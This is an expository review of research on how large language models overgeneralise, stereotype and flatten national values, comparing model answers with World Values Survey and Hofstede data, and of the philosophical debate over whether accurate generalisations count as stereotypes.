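# Overgeneralisation and Stereotyping of National Values in Language Models

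## National values and how surveys measure them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often attribute values to a whole nationality, for example by saying that Japanese employees defer to their bosses or that Egyptians put religion first. A model may overgeneralise, treating a value that is common in a country as if nearly everyone there held it. It may stereotype, tying a nationality to a fixed and often demeaning trait. It may also overstate or understate how much countries differ. To detect these errors, researchers compare a model's answers with those people gave in international surveys of values, so their conclusions depend on what the surveys measure and how well.

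### What it means for a country to have a value

Psychologists use the word "value" for an abstract guiding principle, such as equality, obedience or freedom, that people consider more or less important. Strictly speaking, only people have values, so a researcher who writes that a country has traditional values is reporting a statistic about its inhabitants, either the share who gave a certain survey answer or the average of all their answers.

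A country's average score on a survey question can be correct and still describe very few of the people surveyed. The World Values Survey, for example, asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). The catalogue entry for the 2017 United States data, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), lists 2,596 respondents, of whom 39.3% chose 10 and 15.7% chose 1. The average is 6.7, but only 11% chose 6 or 7. These figures are unweighted, so they may not represent the whole population.

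People's answers to a set of such questions make up their country's national value profile. Researchers report the profile as averages or as full distributions, which give the percentage of people who chose each option.

### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey (WVS) has collected answers in waves since the early 1980s. The seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is the usual human benchmark for language models. National teams translated a common questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of their country's population. Most interviews took place face to face, but the United States used the web and telephone, and Japan used the web and post. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, a final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan. The seventh wave and its European sister survey together cover more than 156,000 respondents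 in 92 countries and regions. The benchmark is already ageing, since an eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

The survey's best-known product is the Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religion plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values; the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this axis as people's autonomy from family obligations in planning their lives. Countries' positions relative to one another have stayed very stable over four decades, even though many countries moved towards secular-rational and self-expression values as they grew richer and better educated.

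The two axes come from factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. According to an online description of the map hosted by KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variance between countries in ten indicators. That figure is high, but it doesn't measure how much people within each country disagree.

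### Hofstede's six dimensions

The other common benchmark goes back to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed a survey of IBM employees and published the results in 1980. He reduced national differences to four dimensions and later added two more.

| Dimension | What a high score stands for |
|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal |
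| Individualism (against collectivism) | People look after themselves and their immediate family, with no wider group to protect them in return for loyalty |
| Masculinity (against femininity) | Achievement, assertiveness and material success count for more than good relationships and care for the weak |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Unclear or unpredictable situations make people uncomfortable |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and modern education as preparation for the future |
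| Indulgence (against restraint) | Society leaves people free to enjoy life and have fun |

The current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), has 24 questions on values and six on the respondent's background. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks, for example, how often, in the respondent's experience, subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, with five answers from "never" to "always". This question counts towards power distance. Each dimension is calculated from the national average answers to four questions, using a weighted formula. Some questions are only distantly related to the dimension they are meant to measure. For example, the respondent's state of health counts towards uncertainty avoidance, and pride in one's country counts towards long-term orientation.

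It is doubtful whether the module works. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested three of its six scales on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They checked whether answers to the four questions in each scale rise and fall together from country to country. The usual statistic for this, Cronbach's alpha, should exceed 0.70. It was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance, where the negative value means that answers to the questions tended to move in opposite directions. Country scores from the new data also correlated only weakly with Hofstede's published scores (0.17 to 0.28). Hofstede had blamed an earlier failure of this kind on poorly matched samples, so Gerlach and Eriksson recalculated alpha for young female students alone and found that no scale exceeded 0.37.

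Hofstede's original country scores have held up better than the VSM 2013 questionnaire. Gerlach and Eriksson note that an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found that replications matched the scores fairly closely, though less so as the decades passed. The questionnaire's weakness matters for work on language models because, if real people's answers do not reproduce the published scores, a model that fails to reproduce them is not necessarily wrong about those people.

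### Variation between countries and within them

When researchers pool answers to one question from people in many countries, they can split the total variance, a measure of how widely the answers scatter, into two parts. Between-country variance (B) reflects how far the national averages lie from one another, and within-country variance (W) reflects how far people lie from their own country's average. Country accounts for B / (B + W) of the total variance. This share would be 100% if all people from the same country gave the same answer, and zero if every country had the same average.

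Differences between countries account for a small share of the variation in people's values. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework. They found that 16 to 21% of the variance lay between countries, depending on the dimension, and the rest within them. They also cite Hofstede's own figure for the IBM survey answers, which was only 4.2%.

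The two results differ because the meta-analysis compares group averages rather than individual answers. Averaging largely cancels out individual quirks, which raises the country's share of the variance. Raw individual answers understate that share, because careless answers and misunderstood questions add to the variance within countries but not between them. Taras and colleagues also merged some countries into regions, counting the Arab countries as one unit, so real differences between those countries were treated as differences within a single unit. The true share probably lies between the two results, and it varies by value.

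Surveys outside Hofstede's framework give similar results. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three data sets that measured values differently and covered about 169,000 people in total: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and WVS samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Conformity values were the exception, and the only ones that looked like a plausible marker of a shared national culture. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report that country explains, on average, 2 to 12% of the differences between individuals' values.

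Suppose two equally large countries have bell-shaped distributions of answers, and 10% of the variance lies between them. If we pick one person at random from each, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nationality therefore gives some information about a person's values, but a guess based on nationality alone will often be wrong.

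Inglehart and Welzel, however, argued in 2010 that on their map, differences between countries are much larger than those within them. The ten indicators behind the map may well separate countries better than the average value question does. But the countries' stable positions on the map are not evidence against large variation within them, because an average over a thousand or more respondents can be steady even when the respondents disagree about almost everything. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) used WVS data from 76 countries to measure how far individuals' ratings lay from their country's mean. It found no general trend over time, as the spread grew in some countries and shrank in others.

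People in different countries can hold similar abstract values but differ more in how they act on them. Hanel and colleagues report earlier research finding that Turkish respondents value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In their first study, 630 participants, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom listed situations in which a given value mattered. The typical examples differed in several ways between the countries, but also varied a lot within each. In a second study, participants could still match behaviours to the right value when the examples came only from another country. Surveys about principles and surveys about behaviour may therefore give quite different impressions of how much two nations differ.

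### The ecological fallacy and the dispute over nations

Inferring a person's values from their country's average is known as the ecological fallacy. The inference can be unsound even when the average is accurate. For example, it is a mistake to conclude that a particular engineer will not contradict a manager because the engineer's country scores high on power distance. Researchers also make this mistake. Taras and colleagues quote one study that measured managers' cultural background by their passports, and another that sorted participants into high and low power distance by country of origin.

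Some critics go further and object to the nation as a unit of culture. Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar and a critic of Hofstede since 2002, rejects the idea that a "national culture" drives how a country's population behaves. McSweeney and colleagues (2016) tested two such generalisations, the first against data on industrial conflict, and found that neither had any predictive power. Part of the difficulty is that borders can be drawn for reasons unrelated to culture. Taras and colleagues give the example of modern Nigeria, which dates from 1914, when the British merged two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience.

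Hofstede replied that the dimensions describe nations and were never meant for individuals, that comparisons need matched samples, and that nations "are usually the only kind of units available for comparison". The first point answers the charge of ecological fallacy but does not show that nations are the right groups to average over. A better argument for using nations is that schools, laws, media and welfare systems largely follow national borders, and all plausibly shape values.

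The evidence on whether country separates people's values better than other groupings is mixed. In the meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues, seven categories of occupation separated people better than 32 countries and regions on power distance and individualism, but country did better on masculinity. Age and gender did poorly. Corruption, economic freedom and inequality also seemed to beat country on the statistic Taras and colleagues preferred, but these are largely features of states, so the result is weak evidence against grouping people by state. More recently, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared country with gender, age, education and income in WVS data from 59 countries and found that country separated respondents best. Even when country is the most informative single label in a survey, it can leave most of the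 variation unexplained. National averages are therefore a usable benchmark for language models' statements about nations, but a poor one for their statements about individuals.

### How researchers read a survey answer from a language model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they use a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, to adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. In post-training, they adjust the parameters again, using example answers and judgements about which of two responses is better, so that the model follows instructions and avoids harmful output. A user then steers the model with a prompt, the text it receives as input. The prompt may contain only a survey question, or also an instruction to answer as a person from a certain country.

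Researchers can obtain a model's answer by reading the probabilities it computes for the next token, or by letting it generate text and recording which option it picks. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the second method to put the 24 VSM questions to three models. It repeated each question with five different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance element in text generation) and averaged the results. This gives one position per question, comparable to a national average, but the spread across five runs of the same model is weak evidence of the spread across a population.

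Alternatively, researchers can use the model's probabilities for the answer options instead of its generated text. Jian and colleagues retrieved the 20 most probable first tokens of each answer, kept those that were valid option letters, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They compared the resulting full distribution with the distribution of human answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, in its usual form, 1 for distributions with no overlap.

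Whether a model appears accurate can depend on the metric. If a model put all its probability on 7 when predicting Americans' answers to the question about God, it would miss their average by only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, but its divergence from their actual answers would be about 0.84. The probabilities a model assigns to answers can also be ambiguous. A probability of 40% may be an estimate that 40% of citizens would choose that answer, or it may only reflect uncertainty about what the typical citizen would choose.

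## What counts as overgeneralising or stereotyping a nation's values

Researchers often use "cultural bias" for all the ways a model's account of a country can differ from the survey results. Separating these into six errors is useful because a prompt that reduces one may increase another. All but the evaluative stereotype show up in the percentages of people who give each answer.

### Six errors in one example

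Suppose people in two equally large countries answer the same yes/no survey question. In country A, 70% say yes, and in country B, 45% do, a gap of 25 percentage points. A researcher asks a model to simulate the answers of both populations. The researcher also asks the question without naming a country to get the model's default answer, which is yes 80% of the time.

| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Gap in points (A minus B) |
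|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| Substituting the default answer | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Overgeneralisation (about A) | 95% | any figure | depends on B |
| Flattening | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Caricature | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| Wrong ordering | 45% | 70% | −25 |

A model substitutes its default answer when it gives the same answer for a named country as it would if no country were named. This error is easy to miss when the default happens to be close to the truth. A model with a default of 70% would look well informed about country A but be off by 25 points on country B, even though it ignored both names.

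Overgeneralisation makes a common value look nearly universal, and it can occur with a single country. In country A, it raises the share of yes answers from 70% to something like 95%. In country B, where most people say no, it would lower the share, perhaps to 5%.

Flattening understates the differences that surveys find between countries, and caricature exaggerates them. A researcher who only checks each country against its own survey cannot tell these errors apart. In the table, the flattened and caricatured figures are all wrong by 10 points. Figures of 80% for A and 55% for B would also be wrong by 10 points each, but they would preserve the 25-point gap between the countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the divergence between countries separately from the fit to each country's own survey.

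Wrong ordering means ranking countries incorrectly on a value, whatever the size of the differences. In the table, the gap has the right size but the wrong sign, so a measure of size alone, such as the one Chae and colleagues use, can miss the error. A reversed order can come from how the answer scale is presented rather than from a false belief about the countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. One, Qwen 2.5-7B, ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. On ten of these, the numbers on the answer scale ran against the wording of the question, and the prompt gave the scale only as digits. When Wang named the two ends of the scale in words, the reversals largely disappeared in both models.

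An evaluative stereotype is a fixed association of a nationality with good or bad traits, such as poverty or submissiveness. Percentages cannot reveal it, because they measure how many people hold a view, not how a text portrays those people. A model could reproduce 70% and 45% exactly and still make every character from B poor and servile when a user requests a story. There may also be no survey question about the trait. Favourable associations count too. In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, the philosopher Lawrence Blum (2004) argues that a flattering stereotype, such as that of Asian Americans as hard-working students, is less bad than an insulting one but still hides the variety within the group. Teachers who believe it may overlook struggling Asian American students.

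### How overgeneralisation can produce caricature

If the model simulates people one at a time and gives each person their country's majority answer, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. The gap between the countries grows from 25 points to 100. Country accounts for about 6% of the variance in the survey answers, but all of the variance in the simulated ones.

Each simulated answer is defensible by itself. If someone knows only a person's nationality, the majority answer is the best guess, and it would be right for 70% of people in A and 55% in B. The distortion appears only when someone adds up the guesses and treats the total as a population. It still appears if half the simulated people always give the majority answer and the other half answer as the real population does. In that case, A rises to 85% and B falls to 22.5%, a gap of 62.5 points.

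The result depends on whether each country is above or below 50%. If 55% of people in B had said yes instead of 45%, the same procedure would have put both countries at 100%, erasing a real gap of 15 points. Majority answers therefore produce caricature when the two national majorities disagree and flattening when they agree. A model that caricatures on some questions and flattens on others may be giving the majority answer in both cases.

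When simulated people all give the same answer on a scale with more than two options, the error also depends on which answer they give. On the World Values Survey's question about God, giving every simulated American the same answer would hide the disagreement among real Americans. If that answer were 7, the national average would still be nearly right, but if it were 10, the most common answer, the average would be distorted too.

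### Whether an accurate generalisation can be a stereotype

It is less clear whether a model is stereotyping when it gets the numbers right. If it answers that people in A say yes, it reports what most of them say, and some people think a true generalisation cannot be a stereotype. The philosopher Erin Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, finds this view in a US Supreme Court case, *Nguyen v. INS* (2001). The law made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. Justice Kennedy defended it partly by arguing that mothers have a better chance of forming a close bond with the child, and wrote of this generalisation, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor replied in her dissent that a stereotype can be impermissible even if it has empirical support and holds for most individuals.

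Beeghly agrees with O'Connor, partly because stereotypes often take the form of generics, which are general statements without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Philosophers disagree about what makes a generic true. Ariel Cohen distinguishes absolute generics, which are true if at least half of the group has the property, from relative generics, which are true if the group has it more often than outsiders do. Sarah-Jane Leslie adds that people accept some generics about dangerous properties, such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", even when few members of the group have the property.

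"People in A say yes" is true on both of Cohen's readings if A is compared with B. "People in B say yes" is false on the absolute reading, but true on the relative reading if B is compared with a country where only 30% say yes. Neither sentence gives a percentage, and a reader who takes "people in A say yes" to mean nearly all of them has overgeneralised from a true sentence. Leslie's point about dangerous properties suggests a greater risk for nationalities, since a few violent people could make a sentence about a whole nation sound true.

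Blum defines stereotypes more narrowly, as false or misleading generalisations that people hold rigidly. Blum also rejects the common defence that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". If 20% of people in one nation and 10% in another have a trait, it is twice as common in the first, but four-fifths of the people there still lack it. The comparison supports a much weaker claim than the stereotype, which implies that at least a large majority have the trait. By this standard, a sound statistic such as "70% of people in A say yes" is not a stereotype, but "people in A say yes" may be misleading, depending on how many people readers think it describes.

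Blum and Beeghly disagree more about the word "stereotype" than about what can go wrong. Both accept that people can misuse a generalisation based on accurate figures, most obviously by applying it to individuals. Blum gives the example of Latino students, who at the time had the highest school drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. A teacher is not justified in treating a particular Latino student as a likely drop-out because of this statistic, but may have a reason to watch more closely for signs of trouble. In the two-country example, even the best guess about a person from country B is wrong 45% of the time.

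Trakas (2025) reports in *Introduction to the book symposium* that the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot thinks an accurate stereotype does not always improve a judgement about an individual, even when the evidence about that person is ambiguous. One reason, according to Cardiff University's *The Multiple Ways to Criticise Stereotyping*, is that people who stereotype someone may end up with less information about that person, and so misjudge them, even if the stereotype is accurate.

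Resistance to evidence is harder to detect from a single answer. Blum imagines someone who grew up believing that Midwesterners are unfriendly, visits the Midwest, and drops the belief at once. The belief was false but was not a stereotype, because the person gave it up when faced with evidence. The equivalent test for a model is to add facts about a person and see whether the answer improves. Wang found that some details beyond a respondent's country changed the model's answers, but that adding detail did not consistently improve them. Wang concluded that the country name acts as an assumption that such detail does not revise.

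A true generalisation can also suggest a false explanation. Beeghly discusses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's argument that "women are submissive" may be true on average under male dominance, but that someone who says it implies women are submissive by nature. Calling a nation deferential invites the same inference, even though its people's answers might reflect weak job protection. Beeghly replies to Haslanger that listeners do not always assume a natural cause, and cites studies in which teenagers and adults attributed many differences between men and women to upbringing.

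### How accurate people's stereotypes are

These objections would matter less in practice if most stereotypes were close to the facts, as the social psychologist Lee Jussim argues they are. In *Unasked Questions*, Jussim and colleagues (2018) call stereotype accuracy "one of the largest and most replicable effects in all of social psychology", while granting that some stereotypes are inaccurate. Jussim counts a stereotype as accurate if it matches what the group's members are actually like. In the summary that Beeghly quotes, the evidence covers racial and ethnic groups, gender, sororities, occupations and college majors, but not nationalities, and political stereotypes are a less accurate exception.

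The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that whether stereotypes are accurate depends on what kind of belief they are. A statistical belief is an estimate, such as "70% of people in A say yes", and a survey can check it. A generic belief, such as "people in A say yes", gives no percentage. They argue that generic beliefs are probably not very accurate, and that statistical beliefs may have little influence on how people judge one another. Jussim replies in SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic.

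That complaint is fair when the claim is about people's beliefs. The distinction is still useful for language models, because researchers can test a model for both. A model could estimate percentages well when a prompt asks for them and still write unqualified generics in ordinary prose.

### Agreement about national character without accuracy

There is strong evidence that national stereotypes in particular are inaccurate. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 five-point scales, such as one from anxious to calm. They compared these ratings with average scores on a standard personality questionnaire, drawn from 25,732 self-reports in 30 cultures and 11,479 ratings of individuals by people who knew them in 47 cultures.

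Pairs of raters agreed only weakly about their typical compatriot (the median correlation was 0.17), but averaging about 81 raters per culture gave highly reliable results, with coefficients of 0.96 to 0.97 for the five broad personality traits. Each culture therefore had a stable shared picture of itself, but that picture bore almost no relation to its members' measured personalities. On an index where 1 is a perfect match, the median agreement between perceived and measured profiles was 0.00 when acquaintances rated personality and −0.02 when people rated themselves. Only Poland had a significant match on both measures.

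The raters also exaggerated differences between nations. German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesians rated theirs, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. When acquaintances rated individuals, the largest difference between any two cultures was 8 points. Canadians and Americans had similar measured profiles (a correlation of 0.66), but their descriptions of themselves tended in opposite directions (−0.53). On openness to feelings, the raters' descriptions even put cultures in the wrong order, with people in higher-scoring cultures describing their typical compatriot as less sensitive.

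One possible explanation is that people in some cultures rate more harshly. Terracciano and colleagues checked this by subtracting each person's rating of the typical American from their rating of the typical compatriot, and agreement stayed near zero. Another possible explanation is that people judge an individual against others in the same country, which would make all the measured averages look alike. The researchers answer that these averages vary systematically between cultures and that different measurement methods agree.

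A follow-up, *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (2013), collected 3,323 descriptions of typical adolescents, adults and old people in 26 cultures and again found them only weakly related to assessed traits. The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (Allik, Realo and McCrae, 2023) reaches the same conclusion, but it is not an independent check because all three reviewers took part in the 2005 study.

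The 2005 study measured personality rather than values, which limits what we can infer from it about surveys such as the World Values Survey. Terracciano and colleagues suggest that people may infer national character from a country's customs, history and values. If so, a stereotype could be wrong about how anxious or sociable people are and still reflect what they consider important. The study also does not measure how accurately foreigners would have described a nation, because the raters were describing their own.

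### Why agreement with a survey does not reveal its source

A language model learns from text that includes both survey results and what people say about nations. When a prompt names a country, the model may draw on the country's measured attitudes or on its reputation. Wang, citing the 2005 study, calls the two "observationally the same". If a model answers 70% for country A, the figure is correct whichever of the two it drew on.

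More data can rule out luck as the explanation for a model's correct answers. A random guess puts two countries in the right order half the time, but ten countries only about once in 3.6 million attempts. Even a long run of correct answers does not show that the model has learned more than reputations, because a country's reputation may be accurate on the questions in the test. Questions where reputation and measurement differ are more informative. A model that had learned the measured traits of Canadians and Americans would describe them as similar, while one that had learned their reputations would describe them as near opposites.

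Even that test would leave some doubt about where the model learned the reputation. *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, links the stereotypes of the two nations to the language each uses. A model could therefore learn the same contrast from how Canadians and Americans write, even if its training data contained no opinions about either nation.

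Wang offers indirect evidence that a country's reputation influences a model's estimates of its values. A model that had learned the survey results well should reproduce the distances between countries as well as their order, but Qwen 2.5-7B underestimated the distances and overestimated the average level in all 30 countries. Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours gave a better estimate of its level on 41 of the 42 questions. The model did relatively well on trust in institutions, a subject of much public commentary, and worse on several questions about income, health and safety. Wang suggests that it had learned what people say about a country rather than what residents report about themselves. Wang proposed this only after seeing the results, and larger models may have learned more of the survey data.

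The source of a model's figure matters even when the figure is right, because it affects how far researchers can trust the model on questions they have not checked. A country's reputation may be a good guide to whether it is religious but a poor guide to how safe its people feel walking home at night. Reputation can also outlast the attitudes behind it, and a model that relied on it would then match an older survey but fail on the next one.

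## The values a model shows when no country is named

People who ask a chatbot how to handle a difficult boss, or whether to move in with ageing parents, rarely mention their nationality, but the advice they get still favours some values over others. Most users therefore receive the model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no country or person. This default is also the starting point for any change that naming a country produces.

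### Early results for GPT models

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) describes an early test in which Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten World Values Survey questions and compared the answers with the Inglehart-Welzel map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, autonomy and post-materialism (roughly, caring more about freedom and having a say than about order and economic security). The prompts told the model that it was an average human being but did not name a country. All five models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

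Atari and colleagues had already reported something similar in "Which Humans?" (2023). GPT models answered the World Values Survey more like people from countries culturally close to the United States, according to the summary in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Atari and Tao studies both tested the models of one American company, and Tao and colleagues prompted only in English, so this pattern could have come from the developer, the language or something else.

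### Ten models in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's own experiment was much larger. They took 39 questions from the World Values Survey and the 24 from the VSM 2013, prepared versions in the main languages of 11 countries, and had native speakers check the translations. They put the questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Each question came in four forms. One gave no perspective, and another told the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". The other two told it to reply as, for example, a Turkish person, one in the local language and one in English. They ran each prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 responses between November 2024 and April 2025.

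When the prompt specified no perspective, models switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", adding in the second case that an AI doesn't need leisure time. The researchers left these answers out of their main analysis and used the "human" prompt as the neutral condition. That prompt names no country, but it is slightly narrower than a true default.

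They then correlated the models' answers with national averages on the 23 World Values Survey questions that varied enough between countries. A correlation near 1 means a model and a population give high and low ratings to the same things, and 0 means their ratings are unrelated. In the table below, the first column of figures averages over neutral prompts in all 11 languages. The other columns cover only the prompts aimed at the country in that row.

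| Country | Neutral, all languages | Neutral, local language | Country named, local language | Country named, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
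| Iran | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Turkey | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| India | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The neutral answers resembled those of Germans, Americans, the Dutch and the Japanese, with a wide gap before the next country. Japan's place in this group is less surprising given that Japanese respondents' averages correlate strongly with those of the other three. The choice of questions probably widens the gap. Ten of the 23 are about whether acts such as abortion, divorce or casual sex are justifiable, and the researchers picked them because countries disagree about them. A set weighted towards work and the economy might have separated the countries less.

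### Changing the language and naming the country

Changing the language of a neutral prompt did little to bring the models' answers closer to those of people who speak that language. When prompted in Arabic, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.69 with those of both Germans and Americans, but at only 0.26 with those of Egyptians. When prompted in Russian, they matched Russian respondents less closely than they did on average in the other languages.

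Naming the country helped more than prompting in the local language. The average correlation with the targeted population was 0.47 with the local language alone, 0.57 when the prompt also named the country, and 0.55 when an English prompt named it. A stricter test checks, for each question, whether the models' answers rise and fall from country to country as people's do. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 for language alone, 0.38 for language and country together, and 0.44 for the country named in English. On Hofstede's six dimensions, the figures were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53.

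Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming a country did, but much of that movement had little to do with the speakers' values. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, rated religion as less important in Arabic than in Chinese, the reverse of what Egyptians and Chinese people say. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté suggest that models have better access to comparative knowledge about cultures in English. However, Yong Cao and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT matched a country better in that country's own language.

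A newer experiment found a similar effect of language, although it concerns politics rather than survey values. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models from five countries write for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral text fell between the two partisan ones. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. The pattern matched the cultural values of the languages' speakers no better than chance. The wording of individual prompts had an even larger effect, accounting for 88% of all the variation, so the answer to a single phrasing is a poor estimate of a model's default.

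Even naming the country rarely overrode the default. English prompts for an Indian person's answers produced results that correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and 0.20 with Indians'. Egypt was the main exception. English prompts for an Arab perspective produced answers closer to those of Iranians (0.67), Turks (0.62) and Egyptians (0.48) than to those of Germans (0.39) or the Dutch (0.17). Naming a nationality also led to clichés. Llama 3.1 opened several replies as a Russian with "Comrade", and Gemini 1.5 Pro, replying as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

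### A profile that no country holds

The neutral answers fit Germans and the Dutch about as well as Americans, so it would be too simple to call the default American. A correlation can also be high even when the answers are far apart. When rating whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), Americans average 6.5 and the Dutch 9.0. The models averaged 9.9 with prompts aimed at the United States and 10.0 with prompts aimed at the Netherlands. When asked to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, 30% of Americans included religious faith, but the models almost never did when the prompt was aimed at the United States.

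The models were not uniformly liberal either. They rated abortion 5.6 on average across all prompts, close to the middle of the scale, whereas Dutch respondents average 7.6. They also stayed near the midpoint on many other questions. But when they had to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, they favoured the environment in 98% of their answers. In four of the 11 countries, including the United States and Japan, most people put the economy first.

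The default therefore leans towards the values of rich, secular societies but does not match those of any one of them. It may be closer to how models picture the United States than to the values Americans hold. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), three out of four models had a default profile that was closest to their own picture of the United States, but not distinctively close to the norms Americans report.

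### Whether the developer's nationality explains the lean

If developers passed on their own country's values to their models, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether certain acts are justifiable, and the 36-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about matters such as loyalty, authority and preventing harm. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the survey, and about 500 people in each country for the questionnaire.

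Some people and models give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first rescaled each set of answers around its own average. They then compared each model's pattern of answers with each person's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. When nationality wasn't mentioned, both American and Chinese models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. Each population was compared with model answers in its own language. On the World Values Survey, similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference.

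Changing the prompt did not close the gap. On the World Values Survey, a model's similarity to a population rose by about 0.04 when the prompt was in that population's language, and by about as much when the prompt gave the model that population's nationality. Having a developer from the population's country added less than 0.01.

A few subjects accounted for much of the difference. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and beating children as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, leaving out the six items about care and harm shrank the gap by roughly a third. The two national profiles on that questionnaire were not sharply distinct. The average Chinese profile was itself slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, though the models' tilt towards Americans was much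 stronger.

Because this design compares only Americans and Chinese people, it can show that a model is closer to Americans, but not that Americans are its closest match. The experiment by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté partly addresses this limitation. The models they tested, from the United States, France and China, all leaned towards the same four countries.

Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that the developer's country does matter, with Western models putting autonomy first and Chinese models putting harmony first. The findings are compatible, because Chinese models can value harmony more than American models do and still be closer overall to American respondents. The developer's nationality may explain some differences between models, but not the lean they share. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the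 causes of this shared lean include English-language training data and similar post-training methods, but they could not test this because developers keep the details secret.

### The countries a model mentions

A model can also favour a country by using it as an example. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that name no place, such as "What values shape family life?". They translated these into 23 other languages, making 31,680 questions, and gave them to eight models, telling each to choose a place itself. Another model recorded which countries the answers mentioned, and a manual check of 264 items found that record 98% accurate.

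The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Such countries made up between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o mini) of each model's choices. The share was generally higher for languages with little text on the web, reaching 83% for Assamese, compared with 31% for English.

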